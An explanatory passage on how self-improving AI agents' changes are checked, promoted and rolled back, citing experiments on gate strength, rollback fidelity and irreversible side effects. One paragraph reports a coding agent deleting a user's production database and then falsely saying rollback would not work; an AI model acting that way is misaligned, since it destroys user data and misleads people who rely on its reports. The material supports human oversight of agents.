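Over five runs, the model wrote 44 repairs. One failed the static check, 27 failed the in-sample test and 2 failed the held-out test. Regimes promoted the remaining 14.

| Run | Repairs promoted | Held-out score before | Held-out score after | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
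|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 74% | 82% | 10 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 77% | 83% | 8 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 71% | 76% | 7 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 78% | 88% | 11 | 1 |
| E | 6 | 78% | 79% | 7 | 6 |

The gains in runs A and D are each statistically significant when tested alone, but only run D's gain remains significant after correcting for testing five runs. The held-out questions were also used to choose which repairs to keep, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. Nakajima recommends using a third set of questions for the final measurement.

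Run E used a lenient pass rule that only required the score not to fall. All five of its prompt repairs passed, with recorded gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points, so three were accepted for a gain of one point or less. Nakajima proposes requiring a minimum gain of about 2 points and stopping the loop once the gains level off.

Those five figures also show why a record should name both versions being compared. Nakajima states that each gain compares a repair with the version just before it. But in runs D and E, the last repair's gain is identical to the whole run's gain, including the number of answers fixed and broken. The figures would fit better if every comparison was with the starting version. In that case, the gate accepted the fourth prompt repair in run E even though it took the agent from 9 points above its starting score back to that score.

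Two earlier runs had saved only the total gain, so nobody can recover which answers changed. Nakajima then changed the program to log the result for every question. The log makes bad decisions easier to find, but in run E the loop continued even though all the weak promotions were logged.

### Restoring a saved copy

Rollback means restoring the incumbent that a promotion replaced. The dependable way is to put back a saved copy, because asking an agent to undo its work produces another new version, which needs checking like any other.

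*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) compared the two methods on tau2-bench's airline tasks. Wang and Qi changed an agent's prompt, reversed the change, and counted the tasks with the same outcome as the original agent. Because results vary by chance, they also compared the original agent with itself.

| How they reversed the change | Same outcome as the original agent | Original agent compared with itself |
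|---|---|---|
| Restored the saved prompt | 95% | 95% |
| Had a language model write an undo without seeing the old prompt | 75%, 83% and 90% in three attempts | 98% |

Restoring the saved copy worked as well as possible, as expected, because the restored prompt was identical to the original. All three written undos left the agent measurably different, and the gate would have rejected them all. The three were close rewrites of one another, so they are evidence about only one kind of undo.

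A saved copy helps only if it covers what the change damaged. In Replit's coding service, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory, but not the production database, which has a separate recovery tool. In 2025 Replit's agent deleted data from a user's production database, then told the user that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that the user recovered the data anyway. An agent's claim about whether its damage is reversible is another self-report, which a team can test by practising a restore in advance.

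Even with a saved copy, reversal takes time. OpenAI's full rollback of the GPT-4o update took about 24 hours, although a quick change to the model's instructions reduced the harm sooner. Finding the cause can take much longer when several changes overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026 that affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general decline. One change, a line in the prompt that limited the length of answers, had passed several weeks of internal tests. Broader tests after the release showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to the prompt and measures the effect of individual lines.

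### Emails, payments and answers already given

Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one did. Wang and Qi put three approved prompt changes into use, one at a time, and compared the results of 50 tasks with the original agent's. The changes altered the outcome of 17 percent of tasks beyond the normal variation between runs. Across the three changes, 18 tasks went from failure to success and 20 went the other way, so the average score hardly changed. A later rollback wouldn't have helped customers whose requests had already failed.

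Rollback can cause new harm. Suppose an agent makes a payment, and the team restores the agent to a point just before it. The agent no longer has a record of the payment, so it may pay again. Banks use reference numbers to catch such duplicates, but *ACRFence* (2026) points out that a language model may generate a different number the second time, so the bank accepts the payment as new. The paper collects similar problems from 12 agent frameworks, including emails sent twice.

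A compensating action can reverse some outside effects. If an agent deletes rows from a remote database, the compensating action puts them back. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the old rows before each change. On rollback, it restores the agent's own files and reverses the database changes, starting with the latest. It refuses to run any request it couldn't reverse. The system added 1 to 3 percent to the time administration tasks took, but the prototype handles only databases.

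A refund can compensate for a wrong payment, but the customer goes without the money until it arrives. A second email can correct the first but can't make anyone forget it. Few systems offer even partial protection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and retain memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

The best remedy for the proposal that would email every visitor is to delay sending the emails, since that can't be undone. The candidate can write its emails to a queue, where the team reads a sample before approving them. Once approved, the emails can go to a small share of visitors first.

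### When a change can go live without a person

Wang and Qi propose that a change go live unattended only if the team has kept the old version and has measured how accurate its check is. If either condition is missing, their platform blocks the unattended release and records the reason so a person can decide.

One measure of a check's strength is the correlation between its verdicts and those of a trusted reference. A perfect check scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0. On the airline tasks, a judge model scored 0.70. It accepted 10 percent of failed runs and rejected 21 percent of successful ones.

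To test whether weaker checks lead to worse choices, Wang and Qi randomly reversed some of the reference's verdicts, then used the corrupted check to choose among eight candidate changes. As the check's strength fell from 1 to 0, the chosen candidate's success rate also fell, as expected, by up to 6.7 percentage points. However, the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and retail customer-service tasks showed no trend.

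The experiment had little chance of settling the question. The candidate that a perfect check would choose was only 6.9 points better than the average one, so even a random choice lost little. Wang and Qi estimate that they would have needed about 220 held-out tasks instead of 20. Their case for saving the old version is therefore better supported than the one for a minimum strength, and they don't recommend any particular minimum.

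They did find a good reason to measure strength. On their platform, a judge model was supposed to give training data a lower score when a few tasks dominated it. The version in use returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were, and reported no error. They exposed this with a test that takes little effort, which is to remove the property the check should respond to and see whether the score changes.

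### Finding the improvements that the checks rejected

The verified improvement rate depends on the checks as well as the agent. A gate that rejected everything would allow no false promotions, but the verified rate would be zero even if the agent's work were excellent. To learn how many real improvements it has missed, the team has to retest some of the proposals it didn't promote.

Suppose the team randomly picks 6 of the 18 proposals that didn't pass the paired test, runs a much larger test on each, and finds one real improvement. The best estimate is then that 3 of the 18 were real improvements. If the checks missed no others, the agent produced 6 real improvements in 40 proposals, and the checks found half of them. But with only six retested, the true number among the 18 could be anywhere from 1 to 10.

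Each stage needs its own sample because the reasons for rejection differ. The six proposals that left no stored change can't have improved anything, unless the check looked in the wrong place. The seven that failed in the browser may be good ideas with a small fault, such as a broken button. If the agent repairs one and resubmits it, the team should count both attempts. Otherwise, an agent that needs ten tries would look as reliable as one that needs only one.

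Retesting can also reveal a broken gate. In early runs of Regimes, the program installed prompt repairs where the evaluation never read them. Every repair therefore showed zero gain, and the loop discarded it. Nakajima notes that this would have looked like convincing evidence that prompt repairs don't work. Planting a change already known to help would have exposed the fault in one round.

With 3 successes in 40, the agent's long-run success rate under the same checks could plausibly be from 2 to 20 percent, so one month's figure can't show whether a new model or prompt has made the agent better at finding improvements.
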